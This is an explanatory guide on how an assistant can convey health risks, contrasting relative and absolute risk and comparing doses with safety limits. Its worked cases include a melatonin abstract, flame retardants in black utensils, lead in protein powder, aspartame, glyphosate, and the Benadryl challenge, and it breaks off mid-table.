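An assistant should also give the middle estimate, and if it gives either end of the range, it should give both. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, criticise the British National Health Service for telling readers that exercise can lower their risk of early death "by up to 30%". "Up to" is accurate, but readers learn almost nothing from it about what to expect. Brown and de Barra found upper or lower limits of this kind in about a fifth of the claims they analysed on public health websites.

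### When nobody has counted the baseline

Sometimes the assistant has no baseline rate to multiply by the relative risk. Suppose a post claims that an energy drink triples the risk of a rare heart rhythm disturbance in teenagers, and nobody has measured how often teenagers get it. A language model can easily produce a plausible rate, and the user would have no way of knowing it was a guess.

The assistant can often find an upper limit on the condition's rate instead. If all heart-rhythm problems together affect 1 in 5,000 teenagers a year (another invented figure), one rare type cannot be more common than that. The assistant could say: "I can't find how common this condition is at your age, so we can't learn much from 'triple'. All heart-rhythm problems together affect about 1 teenager in 5,000 each year. Even if the claim is right, the drink would add fewer than 2 cases per 5,000 teenagers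 a year." The true rate may be far lower, which is fine as long as the assistant presents its figure as an upper limit.

If there is no ceiling either, the assistant should say that the size of the risk is unknown, even if that answer is unsatisfying. An unknown risk is not necessarily small, since a harm may be uncounted only because it is new.

### Melatonin and heart failure

At the American Heart Association's annual meeting in November 2025, Brooklyn doctor Ekenedilichukwu Nnadi and colleagues presented a study of melatonin, a hormone many people take to help them sleep. They had submitted it as an abstract, a short summary that had not been peer reviewed. News outlets reported that long-term users had a 90% higher risk of heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly.

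The American College of Cardiology's *Research Suggests Long-Term Melatonin Use For Insomnia Increases HF Risk* (2025) describes a study of the health records of 130,828 adults with insomnia, whose average age was 56. Half had a melatonin prescription and had taken the drug for at least a year. The researchers matched them with the other half, who had no melatonin on record but were similar in age, other illnesses, heart drugs and use of health care. They left out anyone who already had heart failure or a prescription for other sleeping pills.

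The table gives the results for the 65,414 people in each group. Its hazard ratio for hospital stays comes from HMP Global Learning Network's *Melatonin for Insomnia Linked to Cardiovascular Harm*. The crude ratio is one count divided by the other.

| Outcome over five years | Melatonin | No melatonin on record | Crude ratio | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New heart failure | 3,021 (4.6%) | 1,797 (2.7%) | 1.68 | 1.89 |
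| Hospital stay related to heart failure | 12,411 (19.0%) | 4,309 (6.6%) | 2.88 | 3.44 |
| Death from any cause | 5,118 (7.8%) | 2,820 (4.3%) | 1.81 | 2.09 |

The headline's 90% comes from rounding up the hazard ratio of 1.89, but dividing 4.6% by 2.7% gives about 1.7, or 70% higher. An assistant that gives those two percentages beside the headline figure should be ready to explain the mismatch if a user notices it.

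The crude ratio is calculated as if the researchers had followed everyone for the full five years. A hazard ratio counts people only while they are under observation, so it allows for records that stop early. For example, if 1,000 users have records that last four years on average and include 40 diagnoses, and 1,000 non-users have records that last five years and include 25, the crude ratio is 40 to 25, or 1.6. But the users have 1 diagnosis per 100 people per year and the non-users have 0.5, so the ratio of the rates is 2.

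Something similar probably happened here. The hazard ratio is higher than the crude ratio for all three outcomes, by 11 to 13% after adjusting for how common each outcome was. We would expect such a consistent gap if the melatonin users' records were about a tenth shorter on average. The extra deaths would explain only a small part of that difference in length. The way the statistical model compared matched patients may also have contributed to the gap.

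The choice of ratio makes little difference to the user, because "about 2 in 100" is a fair summary of either result. The observed difference is 1.9 in 100. Multiplying the 2.7% baseline by the hazard ratio of 1.89 gives a difference of 2.4 in 100, and the ratio's interval of 1.78 to 2.00 gives a range of 2.1 to 2.7. The assistant should not attach that range to the observed 1.9, which lies outside it.

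The hospital figures look odd because four times as many melatonin users had a hospital stay related to heart failure as had a new diagnosis of heart failure. Perhaps the researchers counted a wider set of conditions for the hospital stays. Wilkins (2026), in *Melatonin Use Linked to Massively Increased Risk of Heart Failure*, and Cassella (2026), in *A Common Supplement Displays a Concerning Link to Heart Failure*, both repeat the claim that users were three and a half times as likely to go to hospital, but an assistant should probably leave it out until a full paper explains the difference.

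CTV News' *what to know about melatonin use and heart failure* notes that the study had significant limitations and could not prove that melatonin caused any of this. Everyone in the study had insomnia, but those who take a sleep aid for over a year probably have it worse than most. The Norwegian doctor Fedon Lindberg adds that long-term users may also have more depression, anxiety or sleep apnoea, and that poor sleep itself is associated with a higher risk of heart disease. He was objecting to a Norwegian news site's claim that melatonin "increases" the risk (Lindberg (2026), *Hva sier forskningen om melatonin og hjertesvikt?*).

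Heart failure could also lead to melatonin use, the reverse of what the headlines imply. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) quotes a doctor saying that trouble sleeping can be a symptom of heart failure, because patients get short of breath when they lie down. Someone with early heart failure might start taking melatonin to sleep and be diagnosed a year or two later. The researchers could exclude only people who had already been diagnosed.

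The deaths also suggest that the users were in worse health to begin with. There were 2,298 more deaths among melatonin users than in the comparison group, but only 1,224 more diagnoses of heart failure. Even if all those extra patients had died, more than 1,000 extra deaths would remain unexplained. Illness that the matching missed is a likelier explanation for them, though melatonin could conceivably kill people in some other way.

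One flaw probably works in the other direction. Carlos Egea, a Spanish sleep specialist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to conference abstract*, notes that Americans can buy melatonin without a prescription, so the comparison group may have included many users, which he calls a potentially very significant bias. But this would tend to hide a harm, as unrecorded paracetamol use does in the Danish data, so it can't easily explain why the study found one.

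The existing randomised trials are too small to settle the question. Ang, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Melatonin Supplementation and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, reviewed 14 trials in 1,027 patients with heart disease. None reported a serious adverse event from melatonin, and patients who took it improved more on one measure of how well the heart pumps. The longest heart failure trial lasted 24 weeks. At the rate in Nnadi's abstract, there would be less than one extra case of heart failure among 500 people taking melatonin for that long, so the trials could easily have missed an increase of that size.

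There is little other evidence, although the news makes it seem as if there is more. In September 2026 Wilkins described the ten-month-old abstract as "a new piece of research". Cassella mentions that Saudi Arabia's drug regulator found the evidence "suggestive for causal association". That finding adds little independent support, because the Saudi Food and Drug Authority's *Safety Signal of MELATONIN and the Risk of Cardiac failure* (2026) rests on the same abstract and four case reports that lacked enough information for a proper assessment. In late October Cassella still described the study as awaiting peer review, and no full paper seems to have appeared since.

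Suppose a 34-year-old who takes melatonin gummies most nights asks about the 90% figure. An assistant could answer: "That number comes from a 2025 conference presentation that hasn't been peer-reviewed. The people studied had insomnia and were 56 on average. Over five years, about 5 in 100 of those who took melatonin long-term developed heart failure, compared with about 3 in 100 of the others. The melatonin users may have had worse sleep or poorer health to start with, so nobody knows whether melatonin caused the difference. At 34, your risk is probably well below both figures." The answer avoids the phrase "2 extra cases in 100", which would imply that melatonin caused them.

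### What people make of a relative figure

An assistant needs to convert a relative risk into an absolute one only if people can't do it in their heads. In March 2019 Farmer and colleagues tested this on the BBC News website with a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. One version said that eating more than two portions of mushrooms a week lowered the chances of the condition by 50%. The other said that about 9 in 100 people who ate that much had it, compared with 19 in 100 of those who ate less than one portion a week. The analysis covers 1,093 readers who followed a link at the end of the story to a survey.

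Of the readers who had seen only "50%", 189 had to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median guesses were 17 and 9 in 100, close to the actual risks. Individual guesses were much less accurate, with a median error of 11 percentage points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower, and 97% of the estimates were wrong. Thirty of the 189 readers gave numbers in which mushrooms made the condition more common. Readers who had seen the absolute figures and had to recall them had a median error of 0 for both.

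Farmer and colleagues attribute the accurate medians to the "wisdom of the crowd", in which guesses that are too high cancel out those that are too low. This helps someone polling a crowd, but an assistant answers one person at a time, and that person's guess may be off by 11 points in either direction.

The comparison somewhat favors the absolute version, because its readers only had to remember numbers, while the other group had to work them out, which is harder for almost anyone. It is still the right comparison for a writer choosing between the two versions, because readers of a published absolute version wouldn't have to work anything out either. The readers had chosen to take part, and four in five had a degree, but education did not predict accuracy, so it is hard to say whether a more typical audience would do worse. The story was about a fall in the risk of a fairly common condition,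 while most health scares are about a rise in the risk of something rarer.

Readers found the two versions equally interesting and, with one exception, equally easy to understand. Readers of the relative version rated it less clear if they first had to estimate the absolute risks, presumably because they discovered that they had understood less than they thought.

The wording can change decisions as well as estimates. Farmer and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which 470 clinic patients chose between two equally effective drugs, one described by its relative benefit and the other by its absolute benefit. Of these patients, 57% chose the drug with the relative figure, 15% chose the one with the absolute figure, and only about one in six saw no reason to prefer either.

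That experiment was about benefits. *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) reports a telephone survey on harms, with 952 adults in Michigan. Two-thirds would recommend a drug that protected a friend from a crippling bone disease. When the interviewers told some of them that it would also "double her risk of breast cancer", the share recommending it fell by more than two-thirds. It fell less among those told that the risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

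Hembroff and colleagues regard the stronger reaction as an error, which seems unfair. About one American woman in eight gets breast cancer during her life, so people who heard only "double" had good reason to assume a higher baseline than the survey's and imagine a risk far worse than 2 in 10,000. Whenever an assistant leaves out the baseline, its users will also fill in their own.

Giving the baseline alongside the relative risk is not enough, because many people still get the absolute risk wrong. Bodemer and colleagues told American volunteers online that 30% of patients with diabetes get heart disease and that a drug raises the risk by 20%. The correct result is 36%, but only 33% of the volunteers picked it from five options. Another 39% added the two numbers and chose 50%, and 22% thought that 20% was the risk with the drug. Stating the baseline as "300 of 1,000" instead of "30%" helped,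 but still only 57% answered correctly.

In Denmark, Sorensen and colleagues offered 1,519 people an imaginary drug that would cut their risk of a heart attack by between 10% and 60%. About half accepted it at 10%, and around 60% accepted it at every higher level. Telling people the baseline, 10 deaths in 1,000 over three years, made no significant difference to how many accepted. Yet three-quarters said the size of the effect was not difficult to understand. The choices were hypothetical, and cost and inconvenience may have mattered more to people than the percentages. Still, the results suggest that a user who says "I understand" may have taken in little more than "it works" or "it's dangerous".

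An assistant should therefore do the multiplication itself and give both results. If it says "The risk is 6 in 100, and bacon raises it by 18%", it leaves the user to do the calculation that so many volunteers got wrong.

### When the relative figure is worth keeping

An assistant can make almost any danger sound trivial by converting a relative risk into an absolute one. One extra case of bowel cancer per 100 people who eat 50 grams of processed meat a day may not persuade anyone to eat less of it, but if 10 million people eat that much, it comes to 100,000 extra cases over their lifetimes. That total, the risk difference multiplied by the number of people exposed, is also an absolute figure, so it isn't a reason to prefer relative figures, although people sometimes use it as one. The assistant should give the total if the user wants to know whether a government ought to act.

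The relative figure is more useful than the absolute one for judging whether a link is causal. Confounding can easily produce a modest link, such as the apparent increase of about a fifth in the fever example, but hidden differences between groups would have to be enormous to multiply a risk by ten. An assistant that reports only "2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 50,000" might lead the user to ignore a link that is almost certainly real.

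Farmer and colleagues mention another exception, for dangers that are unlikely but severe and easy to avoid. The chance of dying on any one car journey is tiny, but putting on a seat belt takes little effort, so the relative reduction in risk may be the better guide to whether to wear one.

Mixing the two formats can also mislead. Brown and de Barra describe "mismatched reporting", in which a health body gives the benefits of a test in relative terms and its harms in absolute ones. In their example, a bowel examination cuts deaths by 59% and perforates the bowel in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 cases. An assistant trying to calm someone could do the same without stating anything false, by describing a drug's risk as "only 1 in 1,000" and its benefit as "half as many attacks".

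The relative figure matters most when the user's baseline risk is unusually high. For someone whose family history gives them a 20 in 100 lifetime risk of bowel cancer, the same 18% increase would raise it to nearly 24 in 100, almost four extra cases in 100 instead of one. If melatonin did cause heart failure and the hazard ratio held for everyone, a person with a 20 in 100 chance of heart failure over five years would go to about 34 in 100. Telling that person "about 2 in 100", the average difference in the study, would falsely reassure them.

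## Comparing a dose with a safety limit

Many scares don't come with a disease rate. A laboratory finds lead in a protein powder or a flame retardant in a spatula, and the posts report only that it is there. Laboratories can now measure billionths of a gram, so they will find traces of something unpleasant in almost any product. The assistant should therefore compare the user's dose with a reference dose or a similar limit.

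The assistant needs the amount in a serving, the number of servings the user has in a day, the user's body weight and the limit. Then:

- daily intake = amount per serving × servings per day
- personal limit = limit per kilogram × body weight
- share of the limit = daily intake ÷ personal limit

Some limits, such as those for lead, are already given per person, so the assistant can skip the second line. The assistant should use a realistic intake. For example, someone who has three shakes a week averages less than half a serving a day.

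Many of the mistakes come from misreading units. A milligram is 1,000 micrograms and a microgram is 1,000 nanograms, so confusing one unit with the next makes the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### How regulators set a reference dose

*Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) explains how the US Environmental Protection Agency sets a safety limit. Its scientists usually start with an experiment in which groups of animals get different doses, and look for the highest dose that caused no harmful effect. They divide this "no-effect level" by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. They can divide by further factors if the experiment was short or if even the lowest dose did harm.

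For example, the EPA's *Decabromodiphenyl ether (BDE-209)* (2008) bases its safety limit for this flame retardant on an experiment in which researchers gave newborn mice a single dose and tested their behaviour as adults. Mice that got 20.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight on their third day of life were slower to settle in a new cage. The EPA judged that 2.22 milligrams per kilogram did no harm. It divided that dose by 10 for the difference between species, by 10 for differences between people, and by 3 because the mice had received only one dose. The resulting limit is about 0.007 milligrams, or 7,000 nanograms, per kilogram per day.

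A person who took in twice that amount would still get about 160 times less per kilogram than the mice that showed no apparent harm, so exceeding a reference dose does not necessarily cause harm. But nearly all of that margin is gone if people are ten times as sensitive as mice and this person is ten times as sensitive as most people. The EPA describes a reference dose as uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten. It expects harm to become more likely as people exceed the dose more often or by larger amounts, and warns against treating every dose below it as safe.

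The margin also varies by substance. Scientists have studied fluoride's effects on teeth in sensitive people, and the EPA says its factor might be as small as 1. Twice the limit would then be much more worrying for fluoride than for BDE-209, so an assistant that tells a user they are over a limit should find out how large the margin was.

Reference doses are for harms that have a threshold, a dose below which the body can cope. The EPA generally assumes that any dose of a carcinogen adds some risk, however small, so it assesses cancer separately. A user who asks about cancer therefore needs more than a comparison with a reference dose.

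### Black plastic utensils

In autumn 2024 many news outlets told readers to throw away their black plastic spatulas. They were reporting a paper in *Chemosphere* by two researchers at Toxic-Free Future, an American campaign group, and a chemist in Amsterdam. The team had found flame retardants, apparently from recycled electronics, in black plastic household items. It estimated that someone cooking with a contaminated utensil would take in 34,700 nanograms of the flame retardant BDE-209 a day, close to a limit of 42,000 for a 60-kilogram adult.

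But 7,000 times 60 is 420,000. The Los Angeles Times (2024) credits Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University in Montreal, with spotting the mistake. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) corrected the limit in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*. Liu and colleagues (2025) published a second correction under the same title that September, because they had also misread the intake formula.

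| Version | Daily intake (ng) | Limit for a 60 kg adult (ng) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 34,700 | 42,000 | 83% |
| First correction, December 2024 | 34,700 | 420,000 | 8% |
| Second correction, September 2025 | 7,900 | 420,000 | 2% |

The first correction got far more attention, so an assistant may well repeat the 8% today. It could have caught the first mistake by doing the multiplication itself, but to catch the second, it would have had to search for later corrections or check the cooking experiments behind the formula.

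The 2% figure applies only to someone who owns a contaminated utensil. The researchers screened 203 products, analysed the 20 most likely to contain these flame retardants, and based their estimate on only four of the nine kitchen utensils among those 20. They also assumed that 11.7% of the chemical passes into hot oil, a figure from another team's experiments, and acknowledged that nobody knows whether this is too high or too low for ordinary cooking.

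Liu and colleagues maintain that their main finding stands. They set out to learn whether these products contain flame retardants, not whether the exposure was unacceptable, and the products do contain them, even where the plastic doesn't need to resist fire. That is a fair defence of the paper, but not of the comparison that made the story so alarming. Schwarcz partly agrees with them. Still working from the 8% figure, he wrote on McGill University's website that the risk would not make him discard a utensil, but that there should be no flame retardants in it.

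The same number looks less reassuring when compared with normal exposure. According to ATSDR, a US agency that assesses toxic substances, the EPA has estimated that adults take in about 7 nanograms per kilogram a day of all flame retardants in this family, mostly from house dust. For a 60-kilogram adult, that is a little over 400 nanograms a day. If the corrected estimate is right, a contaminated spatula would raise the total almost twentyfold and still leave it at about 2% of the limit for BDE-209. "Twenty times the normal exposure" has the same fault as "doubles your risk" because it gives the increase without the starting amount.

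An assistant could tell a worried cook: "Most black utensils probably contain little or none of this chemical. If yours is contaminated, you'd take in about 2% of the EPA's daily limit, according to the researchers' corrected estimate. The scary figure in the news came from a multiplication error."

### Lead in protein powder

In October 2025 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organization, published lead measurements for 23 protein powders and shakes. Fortune (2025) reports that one serving of Naked Nutrition's Vegan Mass Gainer, which had the most lead, contained 7.7 micrograms. That is about 15 times Consumer Reports' level of concern, 0.5 micrograms a day, but below the Food and Drug Administration's reference level for women of childbearing age, 8.8 micrograms a day. An assistant could make the same product sound alarming or harmless by citing only one of these levels.

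The lower number comes from Proposition 65, a California law that requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals that cause cancer or harm reproduction. For reproductive harm, the law sets the warning level at a thousandth of the dose with no observable effect. Consumer Reports (2025) chose this level as the standard most protective of health. The FDA starts with the amount of lead in the diet that would bring a person's blood to 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, a level that American health officials use to identify children with more lead than most. It divides that amount by about ten and uses the result to judge when lead in food may be a concern.

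Neither number marks where harm begins. AARP, an organization for older Americans, cites the FDA as saying there is no known safe level of lead exposure. The Oman Observer's *Lead found in popular protein powders, shakes* describes official thresholds as an acknowledgement that nobody can avoid lead entirely. So although 7.7 is 88% of the FDA's level, an assistant shouldn't treat the remaining 12% as a safety margin.

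The user also gets lead from other sources. GoodRx, a drug-price website, cites an estimate that the average American adult takes in up to 5.3 micrograms a day from food, water and surroundings. Adding a daily serving of the worst powder would bring that to about 13 micrograms, well above the FDA's level. Ordinary intake alone can be about ten times California's 0.5 micrograms, which shows how strict that threshold is. But PBS News explains that Consumer Reports applies the threshold to a single source, so comparing it with a person's total intake would be unfair.

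Consumer Reports' advice was milder than much of the reaction to it. It cautioned against using the two worst powders at all, suggested limiting two others to once a week, and advised against daily use of most. In OPB's *A study found lead in popular protein powders* (2025), one of its staff said that even the worst powders were far below the concentration of lead that causes immediate harm, and that the concern was lead building up over time. The assistant should look up the user's powder in these results and in the results for the five powders that Consumer Reports' *Heavy Metals in Protein Supplements* (2026) added in January.

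An assistant could tell a 30-year-old woman who has had the worst powder every day for a month: "Each serving has about 7.7 micrograms of lead. That's 15 times a very strict California warning level, and a little under the FDA's level for women your age. You get some lead from other food too, and nobody has found an amount that's completely safe, so I'd switch to a powder with less. A month of shakes is very unlikely to have made you ill. I'd be more concerned about drinking them for years or during pregnancy."

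### Aspartame and the cancer agency's categories

In July 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified the sweetener aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". On the same day a joint committee of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, JECFA, reaffirmed that people could consume up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The two conclusions, both announced in IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), do not contradict each other.

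For a 70-kilogram adult, the limit is 2,800 milligrams of aspartame a day. A can of diet drink contains roughly 200 to 300 milligrams, so the adult would have to drink about 9 to 14 cans a day to reach the limit, assuming they got no aspartame from anything else.

According to the Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Aspartame* (2023), IARC assessed how strong the evidence is that aspartame could cause cancer, while JECFA assessed the risk to people who consume it in food. IARC puts substances into Group 1 (carcinogenic), Group 2A (probably carcinogenic), Group 2B (possibly carcinogenic) or Group 3 (not classifiable). Aspartame is in Group 2B because the evidence in humans is "limited", meaning some studies show a link but chance, bias or confounding could explain it.

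IARC's groups reflect how strong the evidence is that a substance causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Processed meat and tobacco smoke are both in Group 1 because IARC is confident that both cause cancer. Yet smoking multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer many times over, while a daily hot dog raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. A Group 2B substance could turn out to be quite dangerous if the few existing studies were poor. A user can easily mistake "possibly," which describes what scientists know, for a small but definite chance of getting cancer.

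The figure of 9 to 14 cans can also be falsely reassuring. An acceptable daily intake, like a reference dose, assumes a threshold below which a substance does no harm. If aspartame did cause cancer and there were no threshold, staying under the limit would not reduce the risk to zero. The assistant can say that two cans a day is far below the limit and that nobody has shown that aspartame causes cancer, but it should not offer the number of cans as proof that aspartame doesn't.

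### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller and the active ingredient in Roundup. IARC placed it in Group 2A in 2015. The EPA has long said it is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", and regulators in the European Union, Canada and Japan have reached similar conclusions.

In November 2026, scientists at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, part of the US National Institutes of Health, posted two reviews and a summary that seemed to side with IARC. One review linked glyphosate-based weedkillers to blood cancers in people, and the other found several types of tumour in laboratory animals (*Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide*, Inland News Today, 2026, reprinted from *The Washington Post*). None of the three papers has been peer reviewed (Gillam, *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause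 Cancer*, 2026).

The three NIH reviews of glyphosate contain no new experiments, and readers drew opposite conclusions from them. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), from the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental campaign group, emphasises strong evidence in animals. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026), from the epidemiology blog Health Nerd, calls the human results "very solidly null" because the two human studies that the reviewers rated highest show no association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the blood cancer at issue.

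The wording of the reviews is weaker than "can cause cancer" and stronger than "solidly null". The review of human studies reports a positive association but adds that "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out", because different studies linked the weedkiller to different types of lymphoma. The summary says that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen" and that the effects were mostly small and did not appear in every study.

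The agencies have long disagreed partly because they asked different questions. A WHO and FAO committee in 2016 considered only residues in food, whereas IARC asked whether glyphosate could cause cancer at any dose. The new reviews are closer to IARC's approach because they assess hazard, as the title of their protocols indicates. Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues (2026) planned the review of human studies in *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol*, and Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues (2026) wrote a protocol of the same name for the animal studies.

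The EPA's "not likely to be carcinogenic" is also a statement about a hazard, so the EPA and IARC do disagree. FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) describes several reasons. IARC uses only public data, while regulators also see unpublished company studies. IARC counted kidney tumours in mice as evidence, but the EPA discounted them after a re-examination found a tumour in an untreated mouse. IARC found strong evidence that glyphosate damages DNA, but the EPA concluded that it causes no mutations when people swallow it.

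IARC and the EPA disagreed less about the human studies than their verdicts suggest. IARC called that evidence limited, and the EPA said in 2017 that it could not determine whether there was a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The largest study followed more than 54,000 licensed pesticide users, mostly in farming, and found no association. A 2019 analysis that pooled several studies found a 41% higher rate of the disease among the most heavily exposed people. The EPA questioned the decision to single out that group. Luoping Zhang, who led the analysis, replied that anyone would expect to see an effect in heavily exposed people. That expectation is reasonable, but researchers who choose one group out of several can also pick up a chance result.

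There are reasons to be suspicious of both sides. FactCheck.org reports that in December 2025 a journal retracted a well-known review of glyphosate's safety, after an internal email suggested that Monsanto, the herbicide's manufacturer, had ghostwritten it. Zhang has been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto. According to the Center for Biological Diversity, a federal court threw out the EPA's cancer finding in 2022, partly because the agency hadn't followed its own guidelines. The EPA is now reviewing glyphosate again.

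An assistant can still make a useful comparison for food. Suppose a test finds an invented figure of one part per million of glyphosate in a breakfast cereal. A 50-gram bowl would contain 0.05 milligrams. ATSDR (2020) sets a short-term limit of 1 milligram per kilogram a day, or 70 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult, so the bowl contains less than a thousandth of the limit. However, the agency based that limit on diarrhoea in pregnant rabbits, so being under it doesn't rule out a cancer risk. To address cancer, the assistant has to compare the dose in the bowl with the doses in the cancer studies. In a large 2025 rat study, according to Health Nerd, the tumours appeared mostly at 50 milligrams per kilogram a day, about 70,000 times what the bowl would provide. Other scientists have criticised the study's methods, but some who signed a March 2026 statement against glyphosate think the study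 shows a danger at ordinary doses.

Someone who has sprayed Roundup for 20 years needs a different answer. About 2 in 100 Americans get non-Hodgkin lymphoma during their lives. If the 41% increase is real and glyphosate causes it, nearly 3 in 100 heavy users would get the disease.

An assistant could combine the two: "The traces in cereal are very unlikely to give you cancer. People who spray weedkiller often, for years, may have a slightly higher risk of one blood cancer, but scientists still disagree about that. Three government papers from November 2026 found a link but couldn't rule out chance. If you spray it yourself, you can reduce your exposure by wearing gloves and keeping it off your skin."

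### Where the comparison breaks down

Children often take in more of a substance for their weight than adults do. ATSDR cites flame retardant intakes of 47 nanograms per kilogram a day at ages one to five and 7 for adults. The difference is largely because small children swallow more dust. Children's personal limits are also lower. A 25-kilogram child would reach the aspartame limit after 3 to 5 cans, and the worst protein powder has three and a half times the 2.2 micrograms of lead that the FDA uses as its daily reference level for children. An assistant that doesn't know who will be eating the food should ask, or give figures for both children and adults.

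A person's average dose can be low even if they receive a harmful dose at a sensitive age. In the BDE-209 experiment, a single dose affected mice that received it at three days old, but mice that received the same amount at ten days old showed no effect. A low yearly average may therefore be a poor guide to risk during pregnancy or for a newborn.

The calculation also treats each substance as if it were the only one. Toxicologists sometimes add up the shares for chemicals that harm the body in the same way, so that five chemicals, each at 30% of its limit, come to 150%. The assistant seldom knows enough about the user's other exposures to do this. In *Risk of Combination Effects Between Decabromodiphenyl Ether and Other Polybrominated Diphenyl Ethers*, Kortenkamp, Evans and colleagues (2013) describe BDE-209 as a reservoir that slowly breaks down into more toxic related chemicals, which its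 own reference dose may not fully cover. Glyphosate weedkillers also contain other ingredients, some of which manufacturers keep secret.

Some substances stay in the body much longer than others. The body clears glyphosate quickly, so a person who stops eating it soon has little left, but it stores lead in bone for years. Two people with the same intake today can carry very different amounts of lead, and the assistant can't tell from a label how much either one carries. A blood test can show recent exposure.

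Microplastics have no reference dose to divide by. The particles differ in size, shape, material and the chemicals they carry, and researchers have not agreed on a dose that does no harm. An assistant shouldn't use another substance's limit instead. If a user has read that a litre of bottled water contains 100,000 plastic particles, the assistant could answer: "That may well be right, but nobody knows yet how many particles it takes to harm someone, or whether these do. So the high count doesn't show that the water is dangerous, but I can't tell you that it's safe either."

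## Answering questions about dangerous challenges and misused substances

A reference dose is of little help when the activity involves deliberately taking too much. In the "Benadryl challenge", teenagers supposedly overdose on diphenhydramine, an over-the-counter antihistamine used for allergies and sleep, and film themselves hallucinating. The story first spread in 2020 and returned in 2026. That June, CT Mirror (2026) reported that three Connecticut children had died within two months after apparent diphenhydramine overdoses.

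A parent might ask an assistant, "Is the Benadryl challenge real, and should I worry about my 14-year-old?" The parent wants to know whether the challenge is spreading, how likely their child is to try it, and how dangerous that would be. On the evidence as of December 2026, it is unclear whether the challenge is spreading, and the child is unlikely to try it, but doing so would be very dangerous.

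An assistant that answers only one of these questions will mislead the parent. If it says only that nobody has confirmed a trend, the parent may leave a large bottle of the drug in the bathroom cabinet. If it describes only what an overdose does, the parent may think any teenager with a phone is in immediate danger.

### Is the challenge spreading?

Officials have warned about the Benadryl challenge since September 2020, when the FDA (2020) cited news reports of teenagers ending up in emergency rooms. Because the warning was based on those reports, it added little evidence to them. Dawson (2020), in *The FDA has issued a warning against the TikTok Benadryl challenge*, found little sign of a widespread trend on TikTok, although three teenagers had gone to hospital and one had reportedly died.

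epocrates' *TikTok challenge drives spike in diphenhydramine toxicity among teens* (2025) describes a study of 413 reports to the FDA of harm from diphenhydramine in people aged 10 to 25. Reports exceeded the researchers' forecasts several times after the challenge appeared, with peaks in 2020 and 2023. This suggests the challenge contributed, but the study could not confirm the cause, despite the headline. Publicity can also prompt doctors to report cases they would not otherwise have reported.

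The Minnesota Department of Health's *Intentional Benadryl Misuse* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that poison-centre calls about young people deliberately taking the drug were "nearly zero" before 2020 and then rose sharply. This is hard to reconcile with national data, in which poison centres recorded 5,191 suspected suicide attempts with diphenhydramine among 10- to 19-year-olds in 2016. Minnesota's share by population would be nearly 90. Perhaps the state counted cases differently before 2020. An assistant shouldn't cite the Minnesota figures as proof that TikTok created the problem.

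The Connecticut deaths show how an uncertain link can be reported as fact as people repeat it. The state's Office of the Child Advocate said it could not confirm any connection with the challenge, and FOX 13 News' *3 child Benadryl deaths spark renewed fears of dangerous social media trend* (2026) notes that the office did not give the children's ages either. PhillyVoice (2026) nevertheless described the deaths as "linked to the ongoing social media trend". In July, an article by the health researcher Andrew Yockey, reprinted by Katie Couric Media as *The Benadryl Challenge Isn’t Going Away* (2026), said that four American teenagers had died "participating" in the challenge in May and June. That count probably includes the Connecticut children.

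Yockey also cites an estimate that the challenge may have caused as many as 131 American deaths between 2020 and 2024, or about 26 a year. For comparison, poison centres recorded 65 deaths in 2021 from suspected suicide attempts among people aged 10 to 19, for all drugs and poisons combined. Poison centres miss many deaths, and they wouldn't count a death from a dare as a suspected suicide attempt, so 26 a year is possible. But before repeating the estimate, an assistant should find out how the researchers decided which deaths to attribute to the challenge.

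Some teenagers are probably copying videos. The Independent's *Officials beg kids to avoid viral Benadryl challenge after five hospitalized* (2026) reports that at least five children in San Diego went to hospital after trying the challenge. Nobody seems to know how many others there are.

### What the poison-centre figures count

The most quoted figures come from *Increase in Diphenhydramine Abuse Among Teens Reported to U.S. Poison Centers* (2026), an advisory from America's Poison Centers, the association of the country's poison centres. In the first five months of 2026, the centres recorded 6,179 cases in which someone aged 13 to 19 had taken only diphenhydramine. They classed 13.2% of these as intentional abuse, meaning the teenager took the drug to get high.

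To turn the count into a rate, the assistant needs to know how many American teenagers there are. Counts and rates in *Suspected Suicide Attempts by Self-Poisoning Among Persons Aged 10–19 Years*, by Farah, Rege and colleagues, imply about 29.8 million people aged 13 to 19 in 2021, and the number will not have changed much since. Dividing 6,179 by 29.8 million gives about 2 cases per 10,000 teenagers in five months. The roughly 816 abuse cases alone come to about 3 per 100,000.

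These figures don't measure how many people use a substance or how many are injured by it. Reporting is voluntary, so a teenager who takes an overdose at a friend's house and sleeps it off never appears in the data. Poison centres record any actual or suspected contact with a substance, harmful or not, so a girl who accidentally takes her evening tablet twice can count as a case. News coverage may also lead more people to call. Still, many cases are serious enough to reach a doctor. In 2021, hospitals and other health facilities made 80% of the calls about suspected suicide attempts in Farah and colleagues' data.

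The advisory also gives annual totals, and it is easy to combine them wrongly with the five-month figure.

| Who counted | What they counted | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
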